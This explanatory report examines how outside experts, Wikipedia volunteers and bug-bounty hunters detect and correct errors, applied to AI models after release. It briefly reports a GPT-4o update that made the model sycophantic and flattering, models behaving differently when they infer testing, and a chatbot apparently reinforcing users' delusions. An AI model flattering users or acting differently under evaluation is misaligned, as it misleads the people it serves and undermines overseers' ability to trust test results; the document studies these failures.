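# Outside experts as a check on AI models after release

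## How can outside experts catch a model's errors after release?

Companies test AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, before release and fix many faults. Some faults remain, but after release far more people see what the model does. Some of them know more about a given subject than anyone at the company, and they may notice and report the model's mistakes in that subject. Other fields have long relied on similar help. Readers correct Wikipedia articles, and independent researchers report security flaws in commercial software, often for money.

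An expert crowd is the group of people outside the developer who have relevant knowledge and check a model's behaviour or output without being assigned to. "Expert" is meant loosely here, so a native Welsh speaker counts as an expert on whether a Welsh translation sounds right, and a ward nurse counts as one on whether a suggested rota could work.

### Terms

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form, distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows unsafe, insecure or otherwise undesirable effects, whether or not harm has yet occurred. An incident is a real event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug has a flaw from the day of its release, and an incident occurs when somebody takes the dose and is harmed. A regression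 is a loss of quality caused by a change to a model or to the product around it.

Two delays measure how quickly errors are caught and fixed. Detection delay runs from an error's first appearance in public to the first outside report of it, and correction delay runs from that report to the fix. If an error first appears in public on 1 March, a user reports it on 11 March and the company fixes it on 14 March, the detection delay is ten days and the correction delay is three days.

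The reliability of outside reports can be measured by coverage, the share of all the model's errors that outsiders find, and precision, the share of their reports that are right. For example, a model might have 200 errors, and the public might send in 150 reports. If 120 of those reports are right but many are duplicates, so that they identify only 80 different errors, precision is 80% and coverage is 40%. The company can calculate precision by checking the reports, but it can only estimate coverage because it doesn't know how many errors nobody has found.

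### Why errors survive testing before release

Part of the answer is arithmetic. A typical test set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while a released model processes billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out. If query number i has a probability pᵢ of producing some bad behaviour, the chance that the behaviour turns up at least once in n queries is

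1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A mistake that occurs once in a million answers has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 questions. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, according to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At that volume, the same mistake would occur about 18,000 times a week.

Bigger tests help, but Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who studied OpenAI's own releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found two other weaknesses in the usual tests. Developers choose many of the prompts because they are difficult or provocative, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary use. A model may also behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. The researchers instead took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after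 a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts on the same categories. Some of its predictions were still far off. A misbehaviour the researchers call calculator hacking was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as they had predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7), mostly because the simulated setting differed from the real product. They also expected the method to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only down to a frequency of about 0.003%, thirty times that of the one-in-a-million mistake.

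Outside experts can also catch errors because they know things the developer doesn't. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Users who knew what a synagogue looks like could recognise the error without technical expertise or a deliberate search, but the testers had not thought to check for it.

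A model can also do well on release tests that don't measure its main fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update scored well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the good results. Public complaints helped to end the fault, and the company began to withdraw the update within days. Users had probably also helped to cause it, because OpenAI had added their thumbs-up ratings to the training signal.

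A second model can do some of the outside experts' work. In one experiment, a strong model found and repaired most planted errors by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers to difficult questions by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, changing a name or reversing a logical condition. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with and without a comment from a simulated user. The larger model repaired 86.3% of the errors without a comment and 95.6% with one, while the smaller model repaired 42.7% without and 77.9% with.

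A still stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected answer to the uncorrected one just 54.6% of the time when the larger model had needed the user's comment to fix the error. A model also judged less accurately on the questions where it had needed help. Automated reviewers therefore tend to be weakest where outside help matters most. The experiment makes users look somewhat more helpful than they are, because its simulated users already knew about the error. In real conversations, comments raised the larger model's repair rate from 70% to 89%, but human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic scoring, so those figures are less reliable.

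### Five steps from an error to a fix

To get an error fixed, an outsider must see it, recognise it as an error and report it. The report must then reach the right team, and that team must act on it.

Whether an outside expert sees an error depends partly on luck. In spring 2026, programmers complained for six weeks that Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, had got worse, but they described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes this to three unrelated changes to the product. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so programmers outside that slice could not see its effects.

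Recognising an error takes attention as well as knowledge, and people limit how much attention they give. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users. One described checking answers more by gut feeling than by reading line by line, and another admitted to pasting answers in without thought when time was short. The sample is small, but an experiment reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points the same way. Researchers put misinformation into a chatbot's answers and watched people work with them. Those who resisted it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had verified an answer, while those who fell for it kept returning to the chatbot's text. A fluent wrong answer can satisfy readers, who then have no reason to report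 it.

Even users who notice a model's errors mostly don't report them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Every answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developers pressed one for about 0.6% of roughly 36,000 turns. They expressed displeasure to the assistant more often, with a negative tone in about 7% of turns. Feedback looks similarly rare in public chatbots. Sharma and colleagues cite a count in which 38,992 of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, under 4%, contained any feedback. Their interviewees said that instead of giving feedback, they rephrased the question, started a new chat, tried a rival product or did the job themselves. Several of the less experienced users had not known that they could give feedback.

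Specialists who deliberately probe models have another reason not to report errors, because a company's terms of service may forbid the probing. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel argue that this deters reporting. They ask developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test systems in good faith.

When someone does report an error, the report may still not reach the people who could fix it. A complaint typed into a chat stays in the company's logs, where no engineer will read it unless someone searches for it. Formal channels can be hard to find. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, who surveyed 12 reporting systems, found that even experienced AI researchers often did not know where to send a report. Someone at the company must then triage the reports, sorting them by validity, urgency and who should act on them. This is slow when a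 report omits the model's version or whether the user reached it through a website or another firm's product. A flaw may also affect several companies' models, and the company that hears of it first rarely tells the others.

Whether the team acts depends on how hard the fix is and how much pressure it feels. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, compare the sycophancy episode with other complaints from about the same time. People on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have fed "spiritual delusions". National magazines covered the story, but Dai and colleagues saw no response as decisive as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI could fix the sudden change by restoring the old version, whereas the delusions had built up over weeks of conversation. Dai and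 colleagues suspect a second cause. Likes and reposts on Twitter made it easy to see how many people had the same problem, while a Reddit thread or magazine feature presents one person's story at a time. This second explanation is plausible, but it is a conjecture from two cases.

### The chance that someone reports an error

The first three steps lend themselves to a simple calculation. Suppose that n people see an error. Let q be the share of them who are qualified to judge it, s the chance that a qualified person notices it, and r the chance that a person who has noticed it reports it. Any one viewer then reports the error with probability q·s·r and fails to do so with probability 1 − q·s·r. The chance that all n viewers fail is that second number multiplied by itself n times, so the chance P of at least one report is

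P = 1 − (1 − q·s·r)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one viewer in a hundred is qualified to spot an error, one in ten of those notices it, and one in a hundred of those who notice reports it. The chance that any given viewer reports the error, q·s·r, is then 1 in 100,000. P, the chance of at least one report, is about 1% if a thousand people see the error, 50% at roughly 69,000 viewers, and about 99.995% at a million.

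The result depends on the product n·q·s·r, the expected number of reports, which is ten for the million viewers and one hundredth for the thousand. When q·s·r is small, P is very close to 1 − e^(−n·q·s·r), so doubling any one of the four factors, such as the audience or the share of people who report, has about the same effect. The product also gives a rough detection delay. The one-in-a-million mistake would reach 18,000 ChatGPT users each week. At 1 report per 100,000 viewers, the company can expect 0.18 reports a week, so the first would take between five and six weeks to arrive on average.

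The same kind of curve has been used in software usability testing. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, found that it fitted the relationship between the number of participating users or evaluators and the number of problems found well in 11 studies. However, those participants had agreed to take part in a test, and researchers collected what they found. Members of the public have not been asked to test a model, and nobody collects their findings by default.

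The formula's weakest point is its assumption that viewers act independently. People with the same education tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If there is a 30% chance that every qualified reader holds the same mistaken belief as the model, P cannot rise above 70%, however large the audience. Viewers also influence one another. Some stay silent because they assume others have already written in, which lowers r as n grows. The opposite also happens, when one public complaint prompts hundreds of people to look for errors.

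A different problem is that using one average value of q·s·r for a whole collection of errors can overstate coverage. Suppose one viewer in 50,000 reports each of the easier half of a model's errors, and nobody is in a position to notice the other half. The average is 1 in 100,000, so with a million viewers per error the formula gives 99.995% coverage, when actual coverage is 50%. Variation among viewers, by contrast, helps the public, because one specialist who is certain to notice and report an error is more useful than 100,000 average readers, who together would produce a report only 63% of the time.

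Nor does a larger audience repair the last two steps. If nobody reads the company's mailbox, ten reports achieve no more than one.

### Shared pages and private answers

In the formula, n is the number of people who see the same error. Every reader of an encyclopaedia article sees the same text, so an error stays there until someone who knows better reads it. But a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and most answers have only one reader. With the invented figures, P falls to 0.001% when n is 1.

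The real figure may be lower still, because the one reader is poorly placed to judge the answer. According to the same usage figures, about 49% of ChatGPT messages fall into the category OpenAI calls "asking". People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so q is close to zero for the answers where a factual mistake matters. Probably nobody will ever notice a wrong date or an invented reference given once to one student.

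If a model makes the same kind of mistake in a small share of a very large number of conversations, thousands of people will see it, including some experts who were only testing the model or using it to save time. But each of them sees one odd answer and cannot tell whether it is a fluke or part of a pattern. Dai and colleagues note that many similar bad experiences may imply a fault in the system, although one person's experience does not by itself. An odd answer is also hard to check because the same prompt can produce a good answer the next time. Jones and colleagues found that many queries produce a given bad behaviour only occasionally. If a prompt goes wrong 1% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has just under a 10% chance of seeing the problem.

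Users can make private output public so that others can check it. Shen and colleagues describe how a researcher named Madland posted a photograph of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland. After he posted about the crop too, other users ran their own pictures through the same software, compared results and argued over the evidence. They could do this because anyone could repeat the test and see the results. Dai and colleagues caution about relying on such episodes because social media favours faults that are funny or shocking and that many people share. A fault that affects a small group in an undramatic way may never spread.

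### Wrong output, worsened behaviour and false claims

Outsiders catch errors of three kinds, and each calls for a different sort of knowledge.

A person can catch wrong output by comparing what the model wrote with the truth. Examples include the synagogue labelled as a church and the invented research papers that one of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees kept finding in chatbot answers. The person only needs to know the subject, not how AI works.

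People can tell that a model has got worse only if they remember how it used to perform. Heavy users who give the model similar work every day are therefore best placed to notice a decline, though they are less good at explaining it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic confirmed that users who complained of worse answers had been right, and traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API through which other firms use Claude directly was unaffected. An outsider who compared the products with the API could have suspected that the fault lay in the products, but only Anthropic had the records to confirm it.

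A company can make a false public claim about its model even when the model itself is working as well as before. It might overstate a test score or announce as new a result that was already in the literature. All readers of the claim see the same words, the subject attracts experts, and a specialist who finds the mistake has a professional reason to publish it, so q, s and r are all likely to be higher than for a private answer. A claim can also be accurate and still reassure people more than it should. Twitter stated that it had tested its cropping software for bias before using it, and users later found what those tests had missed. Outsiders have limited access, so they can check a claim only against the evidence the company releases or the behaviour they can reproduce.

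## How quickly do Wikipedia's volunteers correct mistakes?

Wikipedia stores every past version of its articles with the time of each change, so researchers can measure how long a mistake stayed in an article and can often see who removed it. Most have studied the English edition, which has far more volunteers than the editions in less widely spoken languages.

### From an edit to a correction

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and readers see the new text immediately. The software adds each edit to a public feed of recent changes. Volunteers called patrollers work through the feed, often with tools that flag suspicious edits, and compare the text before and after each edit. A patroller who distrusts an edit can revert it, which restores the earlier version, and can send a warning to the account or internet address behind it. The site lists the other edits from that account or address,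 so the patroller can check them for problems too.

Editors who care about particular subjects use watchlists, which show them new edits to the articles they choose. Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, revert crude vandalism faster than any person could. Volunteers depend heavily on these bots. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that malicious edits lasted nearly twice as long when one anti-vandalism bot temporarily failed. An editor who doubts a claim but cannot disprove it can mark it "citation needed", which leaves the sentence in place but warns readers it lacks a source.

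New articles get a separate check. Since November 2007 they have appeared on a special page, where trusted volunteers approve each one or flag it as suspicious. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) found that these volunteers looked at 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

The feed, the watchlists and the anti-vandalism bots all respond to edits, so none of them draws attention to a page that hasn't changed. Editors do reread old articles, but there are too many to check systematically. In 2015 English Wikipedia had 4.8 million articles and about 12,000 veteran editors, or about 400 articles per editor, according to a *Washington Post* story that the news site IOL republished.

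German Wikipedia holds new edits back until an experienced editor has approved them. By 2013 the English edition had introduced this system, known as pending changes, only in a very limited form. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, argued that the existing tools controlled crude vandalism but missed falsified information on pages no experienced editor was watching.

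### Experiments with planted errors

Several people have tested Wikipedia by adding errors on purpose. In one early test, Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, inserted false but ordinary-sounding claims. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* gives two examples: that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that Disney's *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Academy Award for its editing. Volunteers removed all of the errors within three hours and told him off for making things up. Halavais had expected such obscure errors to last for some time.

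That result may make Wikipedia look better at correcting mistakes than it is. If several errors come from one account, an editor who happens to catch one can look up the others. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to avoid this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007, he added small false claims, which he called fibs, to articles on philosophers, and he spread them out so that one would not easily lead to the next. For example, he claimed that Rudolf Carnap's circle played a card game called Whistenschaft and that George Santayana went on a cycling tour of Italy with a novelist.

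Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of the fibs within 48 hours. For the fibs that somebody caught, the median response time was 2 hours 15 minutes, and corrections took about twice as long on the less prominent articles. Magnus's raw data, published as *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 fibs, of which editors reverted 15, marked three as doubtful and left 18 alone. Since editors removed fewer than half, the median fib lasted more than 48 hours.

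Almost all the reverts came early. Within eight hours, editors had reverted 14 fibs and flagged one. Over the next 40 hours, they reverted one of the remaining 21 and flagged two.

The corrections were not independent, despite Magnus's precautions, because some users removed several fibs each. One user removed the fibs about Carl Hempel, Michel de Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them, each about 44 minutes after it appeared. Another removed three in a row after about five hours. A third removed the fibs about John Stuart Mill and Søren Kierkegaard within ten minutes. An hour and a half later, Magnus put a new fib into the Mill article to see how diligent this user was. The user removed that one too and sent a final warning.

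These three people made at least nine of the 15 reverts. If each run of three counts as one catch, and the other six fibs in those runs are excluded from the sample, editors caught nine of 30 fibs, or 30%, compared with 42% in the raw count.

The patrollers who caught fibs did not need to know any philosophy. The one who removed the Hempel fib described his work on Wikipedia as mostly vandal patrol and minor edits. Another user removed a fib about Michel Foucault after three minutes and sent a standard warning about adding material without a reliable source. An editor cut a fib about Martin Heidegger because it gave "undue weight" to something trivial, a reason that would have applied equally if the claim had been true. Checking an edit's source and style is quick and works on any subject, but it offers little protection against a false claim with a respectable-looking reference.

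Obvious vandalism can also lead editors to a less noticeable error nearby. Nobody touched Magnus's fib about David Hume for almost 52 hours. Then a vandal turned a few sentences of the article into sexual nonsense, and the editor who removed the vandalism noticed the fib and marked it "citation needed" two minutes later.

In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar results", although the site and its community had changed. He concedes that the method is crude. The original study used only 36 fibs, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate improvement or decline. The result is still evidence that 15 more years of practice and better software had not made Wikipedia catch nearly everything.

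Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of the site, followed his errors for much longer, but reports of his figures differ. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes Kohs's own post, which describes errors in 30 articles, 63% of which lasted for weeks or months. The *Washington Post* story gives 31 articles and says that editors had not found half of the errors after more than two months. The two percentages are compatible, because an error fixed in its fifth week counts toward the 63% but not the half, but the difference in the number of articles remains unexplained.

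Some of Kohs's errors were absurd and appeared on popular pages. In the article on inflammation, he wrote that the pain comes from rhyolite, a volcanic rock that the human body supposedly releases. He estimated that more than 100,000 people had seen this. After he had removed his errors from eight articles, an administrator blocked his account. Another editor then restored falsehoods, on the principle that a blocked user's edits must be undone. Editors save time by judging an edit by its author, but in this case doing so undid the author's own corrections.

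Kohs wanted to show that Wikipedia does not correct itself, and he chose the articles, so his percentages are a poor guide to the site as a whole. But they fit Magnus's data on timing. Half of Magnus's fibs remained after two days, and about half of Kohs's errors remained after two months. If editors had kept finding errors at the rate of the first few hours, hardly any would have lasted that long.

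### Hoax articles

These experiments involved a few dozen errors each. Kumar and colleagues had a much larger sample because they studied hoax articles, which describe people, events or things that do not exist. They collected 21,218 that had gone through new-page patrol and that editors later flagged as hoaxes and deleted.

Editors flagged 90% of these hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but the share rose only to 92% after a day, 94% after a week and 96% after a month. About 1% lasted for more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Detection slows partly because the hoaxes that get past patrol are better made, and probably also because fewer people read the page with suspicion once patrol is over.

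The 90% figure may overstate the patrollers' success because it covers only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, not those still undetected at the time of the study. The researchers trained a program to recognise hoaxes, ran it on Wikipedia's full history and found some that nobody had discovered. They also left out false statements inside genuine articles, since Wikipedia has no label for a single false fact. Magnus and Kohs planted errors of that sort, and editors caught far fewer of them.

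To see how hoaxes survive, Kumar and colleagues compared 301 that had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day with hoaxes that failed at patrol and genuine articles created on the same days. The successful hoaxes were longer than the genuine articles, with a median of 134 words against 71. They also looked like normal Wikipedia pages, with a median of 11 links to other articles, compared with 12 for genuine articles and zero for failed hoaxes. Genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged as hoaxes had a median of only three links, which suggests that editors were judging partly by appearance.

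About 60% of failed hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 3% of genuine articles. Some hoaxers seem to have prepared for their hoaxes by first mentioning the invented subject in other articles. For 24% of successful hoaxes, the earliest mention elsewhere on Wikipedia appeared less than an hour before the hoax itself, compared with under 5% for genuine articles.

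People are bad at spotting hoaxes that look like genuine articles. The researchers showed volunteers a hoax beside a genuine article and asked which was fake, without letting them search the web or follow links. The volunteers chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' program scored 86% on the same pairs, but it could use the author's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject, which the page doesn't show.

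Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to be caught only slightly sooner (a correlation of −0.23). Before anyone flagged them, 375 hoaxes had drawn more than 1,000 views and 24 had drawn more than 10,000. The number of readers, n in the detection formula, seems to have mattered less than how convincing the hoax was.

Some famous hoaxes survived for years even though people worked on the page. An editor created an article on an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", in July 2007. According to *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia* (Kolbe, 2013), it earned the site's "Good Article" rating that October. It kept the rating for about five years. An article on Jar'Edo Wens, a made-up Aboriginal god, lasted more than nine years. During that time, according to the *Washington Post*, one visitor corrected the grammar and another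 noted the lack of sources. Neither questioned on the page whether the god existed. An article on a fictional mammal called Mustelodon lasted even longer, for 14 years and 9 months (The Signpost, 2020).

False facts in genuine articles can last just as long. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014) describes an invented claim in the article on the children's book character Amelia Bedelia. Over more than five years, many people noticed the claim but nobody suspected it. It was discovered because those responsible confessed.

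### Citations that became wrong

In all these cases, patrollers had at least one chance to catch a falsehood when somebody added it. A sound claim can also become unsound without anyone editing the page. This happens when a journal retracts a scientific paper that the Wikipedia article cites, formally withdrawing it because of error, misconduct or some other serious problem.

Shi and colleagues matched a database of retractions with Wikipedia's records to trace what happened to citations of retracted papers. They found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers across 900 pages. Editors had added 51.5% of these citations before the paper was retracted, and another 20.1% afterward without mentioning the retraction. Together these 845 citations (71.6%) needed repair. For the remaining 28.4%, the article mentioned the retraction from the start.

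Some Wikipedia editors cite papers that have already been retracted without mentioning the retraction. Shi and colleagues suggest that some of them use copies they downloaded earlier, or take references from other publications, and so never see the journal's notice.

A citation counted as corrected when an editor removed it or put a visible warning in the main text. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations and added warnings to 103, which left 278, or about a third, uncorrected. To measure how quickly editors acted, the researchers excluded 83 citations that had been dealt with before the retraction and timed the other 762 from the day when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page.

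The uncorrected citations make it hard to calculate a typical delay. Nobody knows how long they will last, only that they had lasted a certain time when the study ended. Leaving them out would make Wikipedia look too quick, just as the 2 hours 15 minutes did in Magnus's experiment. Survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, solves this by counting each case for as long as it is under observation. On each day when a correction happens, let n be the number of citations still uncorrected and under observation, and d the number that editors correct that day. The share that survives to time t is then

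S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₖ/nₖ),

with one factor for each such day up to t. The median is the time at which S(t) falls to one half.

In a hypothetical example, editors correct three of five invented citations, on days 100, 300 and 400. The other two are still uncorrected when observation of them stops, on days 200 and 500. After day 100, the estimated share still uncorrected is 4/5. On day 300 only three citations remain under observation, so correcting one lowers the share to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. On day 400 it falls below half, to 27%, so the median time to correction is 400 days. Using only the three corrected citations would have given a median of 300 days.

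For the real citations the median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. It varied a great deal by field:

| Field | Citations | Median days to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 |

The slow pace of correction in health is surprising, since Wikipedia has an organised group of volunteers for medical articles. Shi and colleagues suspect that the work has grown beyond what these volunteers can handle. Retractions often come years after an editor has added a citation, so somebody would have to keep rechecking sources that were fine when they were added.

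The study makes these delays look worse for readers than they were. First, a bot called RetractionBot had flagged 59% of the citations before they were corrected or the study ended. The researchers reasonably did not count these flags as corrections, because they appear in the list of references at the foot of an article, where many readers never look. Second, a retracted paper's claim may still be true. Only about half the citations were to papers retracted for fraud, error or unreliable results. Journals retracted others over matters such as authorship or plagiarism.

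Outsiders also disagree about how much the delays matter. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the Wikipedia researcher Laura Kurek notes that retracted papers make up less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers the site cites. Shi replies that the share is low because retractions are rare everywhere. He is right that the share is weak evidence of how quickly Wikipedia corrects mistakes, but it does help readers judge how likely a given citation is to be to a retracted paper.

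### What speeds up a repair

Shi and colleagues also looked for conditions associated with faster or slower correction. They compared hazards, the rates at which editors correct the citations still uncorrected at a given moment. A hazard ratio of 2 means this rate is twice as high under one condition as under another.

A flag from RetractionBot had the highest ratio, 2.34. The bot downloads a list of retractions, compares it with the citations on Wikipedia and marks any matches. The researchers counted each citation as unflagged until the day the bot flagged it. Otherwise they would have attributed to the bot the time that citations had to survive before it could flag them.

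Editors corrected citations of open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, faster than others, with a ratio of 1.68. Correction was also faster where the article had described the paper as disputed from the start, with a ratio of 1.63. Citations of papers that got more attention on Twitter before the risk period were corrected faster too, though this advantage faded with time. Citations of papers that other scientists cited heavily were corrected more slowly, with a ratio of 0.85 for each standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Editors may hesitate to challenge a paper that seems authoritative.

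The number of people who had edited a page made no significant difference. Pages in more of Wikipedia's subject categories were repaired faster, perhaps because volunteers use the categories to find pages for systematic clean-up. These are correlations, so they cannot prove that the bot or the categories caused the repairs. A causal effect is easy to believe for the bot, because a retraction leaves no trace in the article's history and the bot's flag shows editors exactly which reference has a problem.

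This also explains why Wikipedia can look fast in one study and slow in another. Volunteers quickly check new, conspicuous changes and respond well to events that everyone is following. Avieson, in *Editors, sources and the go back button*, credits the site with blocking false health information during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain it. An old claim that has quietly become false doesn't get this attention. The retraction notice has already made the fault public, so the 1,344 days are almost entirely correction delay. Someone had found the problem, but no editor who would fix the page had heard about it.

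Magnus considered comparing the early panic about Wikipedia with the current one about generative AI. In a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he recalls a talk in which Jim Hendler made the same comparison. Hendler noted that people got used to Wikipedia's errors, but that its community also changed its practices to deal with some of them. Magnus adds that something like ChatGPT has no culture or practices in the same sense. It can acquire errors the way Wikipedia's citations do. Medical advice that was sound when a company trained its model may become wrong a year later, and because the model's answer stays the same, users have no particular reason to check it again.

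## What do bug bounties show about paying outsiders to find faults?

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports of faults. Most of the money goes to people who find vulnerabilities, the faults that an attacker could use to steal data or take control of a computer. These bug hunters include full-time security researchers, employees of other companies and academics. In 2023, Google paid 632 of them in 68 countries, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

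### From a report to a reward

A company first publishes the scope of its bounty, meaning the products and kinds of fault it will pay for. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, cover almost any security bug in the Chrome browser. Companies also publish a table of rewards. In Google's main programme, as Wang and colleagues explain, the maximum reward depends on the type of attack and on how sensitive the affected service is. Google's reviewers decide the actual sum, and may pay less if the attack would be hard to carry out or more if the report is unusually good.

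A hunter who finds a vulnerability sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. Under Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, the report must at least name the browser version where the hunter saw the vulnerability, and weak reports earn less or nothing. A hunter who also writes the fix can earn another $500 to $2,000.

The company then triages the report. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how a small team does this. Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and is built into many other products. Seven experienced developers who maintain the code handle its security reports, and on average one of them replies within an hour. They quickly dismiss most reports because there is no real security problem, and move ordinary bugs to a public list. If a vulnerability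 is genuine, they work out a first patch with the hunter and agree on a severity of low, medium, high or critical.

Both sides normally keep the report secret until the fix is ready, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The developers then release a corrected version and publish the vulnerability under a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. Users are protected from it only once they install the new version.

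### Do enough eyes make all bugs shallow?

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known argument for relying on outsiders in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote. He meant that if enough people test a program and work on its code, someone will soon understand almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

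Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 bounties run through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes for others. The number of faults found grew as h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many faults. This may be partly because software with many easy faults attracts more hunters.

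Most programmes had a burst of discoveries in the first weeks and then a long decline. Across all 35 programmes, the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that pace, a programme in its tenth week finds faults at about 40% of its first-week rate, and in its hundredth week at about 16%. The running total grows as t^0.6, so it rises by about half each time a programme's age doubles, with no sign of an upper limit.

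We would expect a slow decline in the rate of finds if some faults are easy to find and others hard, the same variation that makes the simple detection formula overstate coverage. If every fault were equally easy to find, the rate would fall much faster, soon to almost nothing. But hunters also leave for other programmes. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

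Bug hunters have good reason to move from one programme to another. Within a single programme, the chance of making a k-th find fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward grew as k^1.40. By the tenth find, the chance was about 1.4% of its starting level and the total reward was about 25 times as large, so the expected payoff (chance multiplied by total reward) had fallen to roughly 35% of its starting level. For hunters who worked across all the programmes, the same calculation gives an expected payoff about 1.5 times as large at the tenth find as at the first.

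Maillart and colleagues attribute this to the limits of any one person's skills and habits of thought. A hunter tries the attacks they know, finds the faults those attacks can reveal, and then has little left to try on the same program. Someone with a different background may still find faults there quickly. The researchers therefore advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping those who have already done well.

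So far the evidence supports a modest version of Raymond's claim, that a larger and more varied group of people finds more faults. Two cases count against the strong version. Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, the open-source library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, falsely state that it was long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords. The faulty version came out in March 2012. A Google researcher reported the fault just over two years later, in April 2014, and a Finnish security company found it independently within days. The fix took about a week.

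Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, an open-source library that Java programs use to record events. It let an attacker take over many of those programs by getting them to record a particular line of text. The flaw had been there since September 2013, more than eight years before an employee of Alibaba's cloud business reported it in November 2021. The first fix followed about two weeks later and turned out to be incomplete.

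Millions of people used this software, but it worked normally for them, so they had no reason to read its code. In the detection formula, n for such a fault is therefore the number of people who study or attack the relevant code, which can be tiny even for a very popular product. Raymond's defenders could reply, perhaps correctly, that too few people had examined the code containing these two faults, but this makes his claim almost impossible to refute, because any long-undetected fault can count as proof that too few people were looking.

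AI tools have since found many more old faults. In a comment on *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), a developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, writes that some newly reported bugs were more than ten years old. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Anthropic's Mythos model to search its code. Another commenter quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. If Mozilla is right, those bugs had gone unnoticed because nobody with the necessary skill had looked in the right place.

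### What the money buys

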